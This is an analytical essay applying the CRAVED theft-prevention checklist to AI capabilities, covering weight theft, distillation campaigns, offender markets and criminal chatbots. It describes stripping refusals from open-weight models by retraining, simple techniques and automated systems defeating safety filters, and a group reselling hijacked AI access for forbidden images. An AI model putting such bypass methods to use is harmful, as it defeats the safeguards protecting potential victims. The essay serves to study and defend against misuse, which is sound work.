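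A general AI model holds thousands of abilities in one file, so somebody who downloads it for translation also gets its ability to write code. The abilities also overlap. The skill that produces a kind letter to a bereaved customer can produce a convincing letter from a false charity, so any list of separate capabilities depends partly on how whoever writes it chooses to divide them.

This limits what CRAVED can rank. "Removable" mostly describes the file, as does "available" once anyone may download it, so every ability in an open-weight model scores much the same on both. A ranking within that model must depend mainly on how useful or enjoyable each ability is to offenders, how visible its use is, and whether they can sell the results. With hosted access, the provider can make some abilities less available by refusing certain requests. But it can do this only as far as it can tell harmful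 requests from harmless ones, and the two charity letters may look alike. Voice cloning sold as a separate service is easier to restrict than the same ability inside a general model.

Bundling also means that an offender who takes a model's weights for one purpose gets every other ability with no extra effort, and may find uses that he had not planned. The exception is distillation, in which a person trains a small model to reproduce one ability of a large one, much as thieves who wanted a Volkswagen Cabriolet's radio could take it and leave the car.

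A developer deciding whether to release a model's weights therefore cannot rely on the average attractiveness of its abilities, because an offender who wants the model for one ability will not care that thousands of others are unattractive.

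## Removable and concealable: getting a capability out and using it unseen

Clarke describes how robbers in the American West lost interest in silver once its owners began shipping it in 600-pound lumps. The silver was worth as much in lumps as in small ingots, so weight alone made the difference. An AI developer who wanted to deter theft in the same way would first have to know what makes a capability hard to remove. Computer files weigh nothing, but a thief still has to move them and then find a machine that can run them.

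### How long a theft takes

The size of a weights file is the number of parameters (the learned numbers) multiplied by the bytes each one takes up. A trillion parameters at one byte each make a terabyte, which is eight trillion bits. A line that carries a gigabit (a billion bits) per second moves them in 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At ten megabits per second, the same file takes 800,000 seconds, or about nine days. The models in this table are hypothetical, and the times assume the thief can use the line's full capacity.

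| Model | Parameters | Bytes each | File size | Time at 1 gigabit per second | Time at 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large language model | 1 trillion | 1 | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 9 days |
| Image model | 3 billion | 2 | 6 gigabytes | 48 seconds | 80 minutes |
| Voice model | 500 million | 2 | 1 gigabyte | 8 seconds | 13 minutes |

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tried to use the large size of its model weights to make them harder to steal. In May 2025 it described "egress bandwidth controls", which limit how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Anyone copying the weights would have to send an unusual amount of data or spend a long time sending it, and security systems could notice the traffic and block it. Anthropic called the controls preliminary and hoped eventually to set the limits so low that even an intruder who had taken over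 much of its network would struggle to get the weights out before someone noticed.

A heavy lump of silver is hard to carry off even when nobody is watching, but a limit on transfer speed only delays a thief. A thief who goes unnoticed can wait nine days, so the limit works only if the transfer takes longer than the company needs to detect it. A small voice model would transfer much faster under the same limit, leaving the company much less time to stop the theft. The limit also applies only on the company's network, so the file can be copied at full speed once it is outside.

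RAND (2024), an American research organisation, counted one clear leak of a leading model, and possibly a second, that nobody could undo, citing a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024. Both developers had already given the model files to selected outsiders, so limits on their own outgoing traffic would not have prevented the leaks.

Some valuable information about a model takes up much less space than its weights. RAND pointed out that a model's architecture, the structure that developers fix before training, is small enough for an engineer to memorize. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adds that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give away some of the techniques that improve AI systems. But a thief who has only the design must still train the model, and RAND cited a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4,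 OpenAI's leading model in 2023. A thief who has the weights needs only the architecture, which the weights may reveal, and computers to run the model. RAND put the running cost in 2024 at less than half a cent for about 750 words.

### What companies promise to withstand

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts to work out how well a company would have to guard its model weights against different attackers, from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states. They identified 38 distinct ways to attack and defined five levels of security, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the study.

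Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that the whole industry apply security roughly at RAND's fourth level to any model that could replace the rare specialists needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic says it cannot commit to this unilaterally. For its own models, it plans to apply protections at least as strong as those it introduced in 2025. Earlier versions of the policy were stricter, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company had promised to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place in time.

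Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. This argument has some merit, since a thief who wants any good model can steal from whichever company guards its model worst. The argument is weaker for a company whose model is clearly ahead of the rest, because a thief could not get the same abilities elsewhere.

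Cutting the computers off from outside networks would make the weights far harder to remove, but a company that sells access has to keep its model online. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* records doubts in May 2026 that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October the company had built prototypes, mainly to measure how much productivity it would lose, and planned to run some models in isolation soon. It aims to harden its internal systems more broadly by July 2027.

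### Does a digital good have any weight?

In a 2005 article reprinted in *Crime and Deviance in Cyberspace* (Wall, 2017), the criminologist Majid Yar tested whether routine activity theory, including the four VIVA properties, still worked online. Yar argued that digital goods keep some "inertia", the property that seemed most likely to fail, because large files are slow to move and the thief needs equipment that can hold them.

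The first kind of inertia has shrunk greatly. According to the book's introductory description, internet speeds grew a thousandfold between 2002 and 2007, from 56 kilobits to 56 megabits per second. Copying a terabyte would take about four and a half years at the lower speed and about 40 hours at the higher one. Later research has done little to settle how much the remaining inertia matters. *Applying routine activity theory to cybercrime* (Leukfeldt and Yar, 2016) tested value, visibility, accessibility and guardianship on a sample of 9,161, but did not test inertia.

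The need for equipment has been a more lasting barrier. A model generally needs its parameters in fast memory to run at a useful speed, so a model with a trillion one-byte parameters needs about a terabyte of it. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about that many parameters. Holding such a model takes eight of Nvidia's H200 data-centre chips, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each, and a server with eight of them costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Users can shrink the file by storing each parameter less precisely, usually with some loss of quality, but even half a terabyte is far more memory than an ordinary home computer has. The six-gigabyte image model in the table would fit on the graphics card of many gaming computers, and the voice model would run on less.

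Yar's argument therefore applies to the largest models but barely to small ones. Even for large models, it is weaker than server prices suggest, because anyone with a payment card can rent the hardware for tens of dollars an hour.

Inertia may also affect how thieves work more than what they choose to steal. *Cybersecurity Expert Perspectives on Data Thieves’ Actions in Digital Environments*, which draws on interviews with security experts, distinguishes choosing a target from the choices thieves make during the attack. A state that wants a rival's best model is unlikely to settle for a worse one because the file is smaller, and will instead look for a better way to move the large one. But a fraudster who needs only a passable voice model will probably take one that runs on the computer he already has.

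Cohen and Felson (1979) linked burglary to the weight of the lightest television on sale, since a thief can leave the heavy ones behind. The corresponding measure for AI is the size of the smallest model that works well enough for the crime. Heavily guarding the best voice-cloning model in the world will do little to prevent fraud if a one-gigabyte model can already fool a grandparent. The measure needs regular updating, because developers keep finding ways to fit the same ability into a smaller model.

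### Taking the ability without the file

Distillation avoids the weight of the file altogether, because it requires only the model's answers, which the provider sends out to customers all day.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in all. That is roughly 700 exchanges per account. If each answer averaged 1,000 words, or about 6,000 bytes, 16 million answers would total 96 gigabytes, about a tenth of the hypothetical terabyte of weights, and would all leave as ordinary customer traffic.

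The three companies concentrated on coding, reasoning and software tool use, which Anthropic considered Claude's most distinctive capabilities. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A thief who had stolen a weights file would have had to break in again to get the new model.

These are one side's accusations. TechInformed reported that none of the three companies had responded publicly when it published its article. Anthropic listed the kinds of evidence it had used, including network addresses and data attached to requests, but did not publish the evidence itself. It also used the case to argue for the restrictions on chip exports to China that it already supported. OpenAI has made a similar accusation. According to Just Security, it told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had got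 round its access restrictions to collect its models' answers. *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Anthropic again named Moonshot and DeepSeek in September 2026.

Anthropic did not report how much of Claude's ability the copies acquired. DeepSeek's work with its own models shows that a great deal can carry over when conditions are good. In January 2025 it trained smaller models on answers from R1, its 671-billion-parameter reasoning model. R1 scored 79.8 percent on a mathematics competition, and a 32-billion-parameter model trained on its answers scored 72.6 percent. This is close to a best case, because DeepSeek could see all of R1's written reasoning and began with a smaller model that was already capable. Mathematical answers are also easy to check, which helps in discarding bad examples. The result gives little indication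 of how well broad knowledge or judgement would transfer.

Distillation also takes money and skill, since the distiller needs a model to start from and computers to train it on. A company is therefore more likely to do it than a lone fraudster. If the company later releases the new model's weights, the fraudster can use the model without having to do the distillation.

### Safeguards after removal

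A copied model comes without the account checks and the filters on requests and answers, which run on the provider's servers. The refusals it learned in training are part of the weights file, but whoever holds the file can remove them with further training. Researchers have repeatedly done this to open-weight models with a modest amount of training, and the models have kept most of their other abilities. Attempts to make refusals resistant to tampering have raised the effort required, but they have often failed when testers tried harder or changed their approach. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data seems more durable, because there is less for an offender to uncover.

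Anthropic thinks that distilled models are unlikely to inherit the original model's safeguards. This seems right if the company doing the copying collects only useful answers and does not train its model to refuse.

Safeguards on hosted models fail too. During 2026 Anthropic paid outsiders to find weaknesses in the filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons. It then ran an automated system against the same eight questions and three generations of filters. Anthropic reports that the system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 combinations of question and filter, and that it took a day or two, compared with weeks or months for the human contests.

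A provider can repair a hosted model. Anthropic describes generating examples similar to a newly discovered trick and training a new filter on them. Every customer then gets the new filter, including the offender. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but people who want the old one can keep using it. The old version's safeguards therefore have to withstand every later attempt to remove them, not just last until the next repair, as a hosted model's do.

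### Hiding the taking

"Concealable" covers both the theft and the later use. Clarke quotes Gerald Mars, who observed in a study of workplace theft that bricks and coal are easy to pilfer because nobody knows exactly how much is in the pile. Stolen data is similarly easy to hide at a company that doesn't measure how much data leaves its systems. According to Anthropic, one benefit of bandwidth limits was that they forced the company to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

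A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the theft will show up only in records of who opened or moved the file. In October 2024 the web page for Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* listed plans for central logs, approval by more than one person before anyone could access the weights, and fake weights as bait. Honest employees have no reason to touch the fake weights, so an alarm on them probably means an intruder.

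Unauthorised use of a model can be easier to hide than bulk copying. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets software use a model. They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. Access remained open for several weeks in 2026, until an outsider alerted Anthropic, which contained the problem within 90 minutes. Nobody took any model weights, which the contractors did not need for this use.

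Distillation is more conspicuous because it requires many answers. One request for help with data analysis looks harmless, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of accounts look suspicious. The companies that Anthropic accused bought access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic still detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. People who download open weights don't need to conceal the download.

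### Hiding the use

Someone who uses a hosted model for a crime describes part of the crime to the provider. The provider can keep the requests, payment details and network addresses, and compare them across accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, shows how much these records can reveal. In one case, Anthropic identified more than 20 organisations that a suspected Russian espionage group had targeted or considered, and worked out which parts of the operation the group had automated.

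Misuse of a hosted model is easier to conceal with some capabilities than others, because logs help only if somebody recognises what they contain. A request to write malicious software may be easy to recognise, but a fake charity's letter looks much like a real one's. Offenders can most easily conceal their use of capabilities that honest customers use in the same way, and have more trouble when a capability requires unusual requests or huge volumes. A stolen account can also point investigators to the wrong person.

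A model on the offender's own computer sends no requests to a provider. ekr (2026), in a draft on AI and computer security, notes that people who use hosted models have to trust the provider with their data. A hospital might run a model privately to protect patient records, and a fraudster gets the same privacy by doing the same. The fraud still leaves traces elsewhere, such as telephone calls and bank transfers. If the model is too large for a home computer, the company that rents out the hardware will have a billing record, though it may not know what the customer asked the model to do.

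This difference distorts the evidence on misuse. Providers can report what they find in their logs, but misuse of a privately run model may never come to light unless the police seize a computer or an offender talks. Published cases therefore overstate the share of misuse that involves hosted models. Anthropic also says that it chose its most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones, so they don't represent misuse even on its own service.

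The published cases show that some offenders will accept the risk of logs, so a capability does not have to be well concealed for them to choose it. One state espionage group used Claude for much of its work, though it could presumably have run an open-weight model on its own machines. It may have judged that Claude's abilities were worth the exposure, or it may have expected to go unnoticed.

Some developers try to make AI outputs recognisable by adding *provenance marks*. A mark can be a hidden pattern in the sound, image or text, or a signed record attached to the file that identifies the system that produced it. An intact, reliable mark on the recording of the supposed grandson would be good evidence that a particular service made the voice, and the service might then be able to link the recording to an account. The mark would not show who used the account or whether they meant harm,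 since an audiobook from the same service would carry the same mark.

A missing mark proves very little, because editing or copying a file can strip the attached record and may damage the hidden pattern. Someone who runs an open-weight model can also often switch marking off. Offenders who care about concealment will prefer tools that add no marks, so the marks will mostly identify honest users and careless offenders.

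For AI, "removable" and "concealable" overlap more than they do for televisions. Once an offender can run a model on his own computer, he has both moved the capability and hidden his use of it from the developer. A ranking that gives full marks for both would count the same advantage twice. A ranking can avoid this by scoring "removable" on how easily an offender can run the capability on equipment he controls, and "concealable" on how hard it is for the developer, the victims and the police to notice the taking or recognise the results.

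## Available, valuable and enjoyable: which capabilities offenders pick up

To misuse a capability, an offender has to be able to get it and have some reason to want it, even if it runs on a home computer and leaves no trace. For AI, "available" can mean how many people can access a capability, at what price and with how much skill. "Valuable" can mean how much it helps the offender do what he was already trying to do. "Enjoyable" covers use for its own sake.

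### Who can reach a capability

Account restrictions stop fewer people than one might expect. OpenAI does not allow access to its models from China, but its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of probably Chinese users who got in through virtual private networks, which disguised their location. They could have used a Chinese model instead, and OpenAI had earlier described a Chinese strategy that favoured running open-weight models locally for this kind of work. OpenAI could not explain why these users had chosen ChatGPT.

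The cost of running an attack differs widely between models. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI tested several models on a simulated attack on a company network that it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. A full run cost about $85 with two of Anthropic's closed models, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cheapest model also got less far into the network. Even $85 would deter few criminals who expected to make money from a break-in.

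Lack of skill used to be a more serious obstacle, and Anthropic argues that AI has largely removed it for hacking. During 2026 it found individuals working alone on campaigns against several victims that it thinks would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. In another of its cases, a group kept recruiting covertly in Syrian Arabic although its operator spoke no Arabic. In a third, one customer, probably a consultant, used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service that covered about 25 million SIM cards. These hand-picked cases show that AI can make up for missing skills, but not how often unskilled people who try this succeed.

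### How far open-weight models trail

Offenders can use the best closed models only through a provider, which may refuse their requests or ban them. A developer's safeguards can therefore keep the newest abilities out of general reach for roughly as long as open-weight models take to catch up.

In the latest estimate, from October 2026, open-weight models are six to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber capabilities. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI. The best open-weight model on it, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models of six or seven months earlier.

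Other estimates vary with the model and the tests. In July 2026 AISI put the cyber gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. AISI tested the previous model, GLM-5.2, on different tasks, so Barry's figure does not show that the gap has started to widen again. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from a US government testing centre, found the model about four months behind on cyber tasks and six months behind overall. Epoch AI measured an average overall lag of four months between January and May 2026.

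Some of these figures may overstate how capable open models are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on tests that anyone can download, but by eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train a model to do well on a test they have seen, so the private tests are probably a better guide to the capabilities an offender would get.

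Whether six months matters depends on what happened during them. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Those organisations used the head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) announced in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that similarly capable models "have now arrived". They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time.

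Barry's six-month estimate suggests that GLM-5.3 had not quite caught up with Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 was out by 17 September, when CAISI published an assessment of it, and six months before its release was mid-March at the latest, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 may have the same kind of ability without being as good at it. It could still turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

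Any score for "available" therefore needs an expiry date. In about half a year, anyone who can rent a server will probably have access to a capability that only the best closed models have today. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip caught up with the best models within a year, so an offender who wants to use his own computer may have to wait a little longer. Offenders don't have to wait for voice cloning or image generation, because good open-weight models already exist.

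### What a capability adds

Suppose a fraudster telephones 100 grandparents, pretending to be a grandson in trouble. He persuades two of them to send £3,000 each if he uses his own voice and complains of a bad line, and three if he uses cloned voices. If the cloning service costs £50, its value to him is the £2,950 it adds to his profit, rather than the whole £9,000 he collects.

The harm to the extra victim depends on who the victim is. A wealthy man might only be annoyed to lose £3,000, while a pensioner might lose her winter heating money and become afraid to answer the telephone. The fraudster gains the same amount from either, so a rating of "valuable" should count his £2,950, and a separate severity rating should cover the victim's suffering.

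A capability can be valuable to offenders even if its output is poor. Deezer, a music streaming service, reported in October 2026 that it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks accounted for only 1 to 3 percent of streams. In 2025, up to 85 percent of the streams of such tracks were fraudulent, which usually means that someone had programs play them to collect royalties. The fraudster needs a large supply of different tracks, whether or not anyone likes them, and AI makes them almost free.

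### Two attempts to measure the help

In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, AISI researchers Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) tried to measure what language models add to fraud. They studied romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of chief executives. With advice from law enforcement, they wrote conversations of twelve requests covering each crime from planning to expansion, and disguised the criminal purpose in some of them while stating it in others. They tested 14 models in various configurations, in a total of 20,088 evaluations.

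Another AI model graded each answer from 1 to 6 on whether an offender could use it immediately and, separately, on whether it went beyond what he could find on the web. For immediate use, 88.5 percent of answers scored 1 or 2, meaning that the model refused or gave only generic information. For information beyond the web, 67.5 percent scored 1 or 2. Only 5.6 percent of answers contained ready-to-use material.

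The choice of model affected how useful the answers were more than anything else the researchers varied. For two open-weight models that other people had retrained to stop refusing, the share of ready-to-use answers rose to 22.5 percent. The most helpful model on this scale was a version of Llama 3.1 with only eight billion parameters, which Meta originally released in 2024. Its predicted score for disguised requests was 3.26, a little better than a draft that still needs work. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest Anthropic model in the test, scored 1.45. Mai and colleagues saw no clear tendency for larger or newer models to give more help.

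Open-weight models lag behind the best models, but this matters little for fraud if an old, small model writes well enough and never refuses. A hacker looking for an unknown flaw in well-defended software has much more reason to want the best model.

The evaluation probably understates how valuable models are to fraudsters. It covered only text, left out the more sophisticated ways of getting past safeguards, and relied on experts' opinions of what a web search would turn up instead of actual searches. More importantly, it measured whether models gave fraudsters useful information, but many fraudsters already know how to commit fraud and want to save labour. A model that translates 500 messages overnight may be very valuable to a romance scammer even if he learns nothing from it.

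For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly gave 77 of them access to the leading language models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet only. Everyone worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five basic tasks such as measuring small amounts of liquid and keeping cells alive. The tasks stood in for skills that could be misused to make a virus, and the models ran without their usual safety filters.

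On the study's main measure, four participants with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks. More of the AI group succeeded at keeping cells alive (68.8 percent against 55.3 percent), but chance could plausibly explain this difference. When the researchers later pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. A value below 1 would mean that AI made success less likely.

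So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they got, they had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People in the AI group did get further through the steps of most tasks. The trial also used models from the summer of 2025, so its results don't show the most that models from late 2026 could add.

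The trial does show why people with access to a model may not be able to use all the capabilities it shows on tests. Models often gave wrong answers on the hardest material, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because laboratory technique is easier to learn by watching than by reading. An experienced biologist might get much more from the same model. Any rating of how "available" or "valuable" a capability is therefore has to specify how skilled the offender is.

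### Use for its own sake

Most criminal uses of AI give the offender little enjoyment, much like the microwave ovens that Clarke's burglars left behind when they took televisions. Few people would translate scam messages or sort stolen records for pleasure. People who make fake sexual images, however, often want the image itself or the victim's humiliation.

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and has it removed, identified 3,440 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. Some people sell this material, but much of the demand comes from people who want to look at it. The increase is too steep for a change in taste to explain. Video generation improved greatly during those two years and spread to models that people could run privately, so offenders probably already wanted such videos and became able to make them.

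Something similar happened with images of adults when the tools became more convenient. At the turn of 2026, users of the social network X found that its built-in AI model, Grok, would undress people in photographs on request. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days. Specialised "nudification" apps, which the European Union has since banned, had offered this ability for years. Grok made it available to millions of people who had never looked for such an app, and they could use it without leaving the conversation they were in.

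Enjoyment draws in people who would not offend for profit. A teenager who would never attempt fraud may make a fake image of a classmate as a joke, without needing a buyer or planning ahead. Small obstacles ought to deter such people fairly well, though they would be less effective against people with a settled sexual interest in children.

Harassment shows why the rating depends on the offender. Someone who uses AI to torment a former girlfriend does it for satisfaction. One of the Chinese groups that OpenAI banned also asked ChatGPT for insulting comments about a well-known dissident. The model refused to write inflammatory or personal ones. Those users probably worked for a company serving local governments, so harassing the dissident was a job for them, and they cared about whether the tool got the work done.

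### What the record of misuse contains

*Generative AI Misuse* (2024), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, classified about 200 incidents of misuse that the media had reported between January 2023 and March 2024. Most involved abilities that were easy to get and needed little technical skill, and imitating people was especially common. *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), by Google's threat analysts, described a similar pattern. Government-backed hackers used Gemini, Google's model, mostly for research, fixing code and writing text, and had not yet gained any new abilities from it.

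Fraudsters also began with mundane uses. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) reports that fraud networks, probably in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, used ChatGPT for scripts, impersonation, translation and conversations with victims. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), offenders were fitting AI into their existing routines instead of inventing new crimes. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reports that by February 2026 they were posing as a dating agency, law firms and American officials. They still had to find victims, and in one dating scam targeted advertisements seem to have done much to attract them, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026).

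Hackers' use of AI has changed more. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) already described criminals who used AI coding agents to help extort money. In most of the hacking operations Anthropic described a year later, AI carried out or coordinated the work, while people chose the targets and reviewed what it had stolen. Coding ability had become more valuable to hackers because they could hand a whole job to AI.

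All these sources select their cases in ways that affect what they can show.

| Source | Misuse that gets counted | Misuse that it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Notable and novel cases on its own service | Routine cases, and use of privately run models |
| OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) | Cases it detected and chose to publish | Parts of an operation that used another company's model |
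| Google's threat analysts | Government-backed hackers and influence operations using Gemini | Ordinary fraudsters |
| Google DeepMind's taxonomy | Incidents that journalists reported | Dull or well-hidden misuse |
| Internet Watch Foundation | Illegal images of children that it finds | Images of adults, and images people keep to themselves |
| Deezer | Tracks it recognises as AI-generated | Tracks that escape its detector, and fraud on other services |
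| Official fraud figures | Frauds that victims report | AI that the victim did not notice |

The choice of topic alone can distort a count of published cases. OpenAI's June 2026 publication covered only the two Chinese influence campaigns, so someone counting cases that month would have ranked political propaganda first, even though most of the posts OpenAI found had attracted little or no attention. Anthropic's 2026 publication doesn't include sexual images among its seven kinds of harm, probably because Claude is mainly a model for text and code, so their absence is not evidence of how popular they are with offenders.

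Cases of voice cloning are especially hard to count. Fraud agencies generally sort cases by the story told to the victim, such as a romance or a family emergency, and the victim seldom has a recording to test. Mai and colleagues cite British figures of £106 million a year lost to romance fraud and 59 percent of reported fraud cases involving identity fraud, but neither figure separates the cases that involved AI. They add that incident reports rarely name the model. Cloned voices also have uses besides fraud. Anthropic found someone connected with an Iranian surveillance unit cloning the voices of three Iranian writers for propaganda.

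Protection also distorts the record of misuse, as it distorts theft records for cigarettes kept behind a counter. Apart from one case of distillation, Anthropic found no misuse of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. Those models had extra safeguards, and few people could use them for much of the period.

The record shows that offenders have used AI to write, translate, code, imitate voices and make sexual images, but it can't rank these uses by how much offenders favor them. Honest customers also use AI heavily for writing and coding, so these capabilities would appear often in misuse reports even if offenders didn't especially favor them, as with the rock and pop cassettes in the Oxford Street record shop. Finding out which capabilities offenders prefer would require a provider to publish each capability's share of detected misuse beside its share of all use, and none of these publications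 includes both figures.

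## Disposable: markets for stolen access and criminal AI services

A burglar who steals for money has to find a buyer for what he takes. Clarke thought that all six CRAVED attributes help explain which goods thieves take, but that how much they take seems to depend mainly on how easily they can sell the goods. This claim is harder to apply to AI than the rest of the checklist, because an offender who obtains a capability can use it without having to sell it.

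### Why thieves need buyers

People who live by theft have to sell far more than they can use themselves, and Clarke notes that they are thought to commit a large share of all thefts. One dealer in stolen car radios had 300 to 400 customers, all looking for the next model up. Whole cars are harder to sell. Although they are valuable and often unguarded, people steal them for profit less often than one might expect. Clarke's explanation is that few thieves have somewhere to store a lot of cars or a regular buyer for them, and that a stolen-car business would attract the police if it grew too large.

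Clarke's other evidence is a sting in which American police posed as dealers and bought stolen cars. He writes in one place that the sting increased car theft nearby by giving thieves somewhere new to sell, and in another only that it may have. The weaker claim is safer. Langworthy's *Do Stings Control Crime?* (1989) analysed crime figures over time for a sting in Birmingham, Alabama, in 1985 and 1986, and concluded that it may have done harm. One operation in one city cannot rule out other reasons for a rise in theft, but Langworthy was worried enough to suggest that police forces consider dropping the tactic.

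If buyers encourage theft, the police might reduce theft by going after the buyers. The criminologist Mike Sutton called this the *market reduction approach*. *Tackling Theft with the Market Reduction Approach* (Sutton, Schneider and Hetherington, 2001) says the approach should make moving, storing and selling stolen goods at least as risky for thieves as stealing them, and make buying or dealing in those goods riskier for everyone. The police might watch the home of a known *fence* (a dealer in stolen goods), or get second-hand shops to record the names of people who sell to them.

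Sutton's interviews with thieves gave some support to this idea. Some new burglars gave up after two or three attempts because they could not sell what they had stolen, while those who sold their first haul tended to carry on. But the interviews also showed that thieves offering goods for sale did more to keep the markets going than dealers placing orders. An experienced thief who loses one buyer can therefore try another shopkeeper.

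A thief takes a risk each time he sells stolen goods. According to Sutton's *Stolen Goods Markets* (2010), a thief who sells only to people he knows is fairly safe but has few customers. Selling to strangers gives him a bigger market, but they may cheat him or lead the police to him.

Evidence that market reduction lowers theft is limited. The Home Office's *Targeting the markets for stolen goods* describes two British police projects that tried it between 1999 and 2002, but deals mainly with how they were run. One took 16 months to understand properly who was dealing with whom. It also spent just over £32,000 on publicity, whose effects were hard to judge. Thieves there told a researcher that they most valued a trusted buyer they could sell to regularly. They disliked second-hand shops, which paid badly and might inform on them.

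### Who buys stolen access

The closest AI equivalent of a stolen television is a stolen account, which can be sold to another criminal or to someone who just wants a cheap subscription. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) studied discussions of AI on cybercrime forums and found a lively trade in accounts on the main chatbot services. Many forum members were reaching their usage limits quickly and wanted cheap premium accounts. Others asked for help getting round bans.

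The best-documented case involves a group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), members collected customers' login credentials that were exposed publicly online. They used these to get into AI services, including Microsoft's, altered what the services would do, and resold access with instructions for making forbidden content, much of it sexual images of celebrities. Some members wrote the tools, others adapted and supplied them, often at several price levels, and buyers made the images.

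Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in December 2024 and named four of them the following February, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. A court let it seize a website that the group depended on. Members then speculated about who had been identified, and Microsoft's lawyers received emails in which suspected members blamed one another. The sender of one email claimed that a single service had more than 3,500 users, but the sender was anonymous and had a grudge, so the figure is unreliable. The whole account also comes from Microsoft, which brought the lawsuit. Still, Sutton's dilemma would lead us to expect this kind of quarrel among people who had sold to strangers and now feared exposure.

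Many people who buy access from unofficial sellers have no criminal purpose. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 unofficial resellers of AI models whose services appeared in 187 academic papers. Most of the researchers using them worked in places such as China, where some AI companies do not offer access. Nobody has shown that these resellers use stolen accounts, but they break the AI companies' rules, and 15 of the 17 were run by individuals who did not clearly identify themselves. Four had closed by the time Zhang and colleagues finished the paper.

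Buyers often did not get the model they had paid for. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 models offered by three of the resellers, and 11 failed a test of whether they were the model advertised. On a set of medical exam questions, a Google model scored about 84 percent when accessed through Google and about 37 percent through the resellers. Customers who used it only for simple tasks, such as editing emails, might not have noticed the difference.

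### Criminal chatbots

Some sellers advertise their chatbots as made for crime. In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) searched nine underground markets and forums and found 14 such services in 2023. Prices ranged from 78 cents for 50 messages to $199 a month. The researchers obtained nine of the services and tried to work out what each ran on. The table shows five of those nine, along with WormGPT, the best known.

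| Service | Advertised price | What it ran on | What had happened by March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadGPT | $120 a month | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 | Its website had shut down |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 | Still working |
| WolfGPT | $150 | An older OpenAI model | Stopped when OpenAI retired the model |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | An older OpenAI model | Stopped when OpenAI retired the model |
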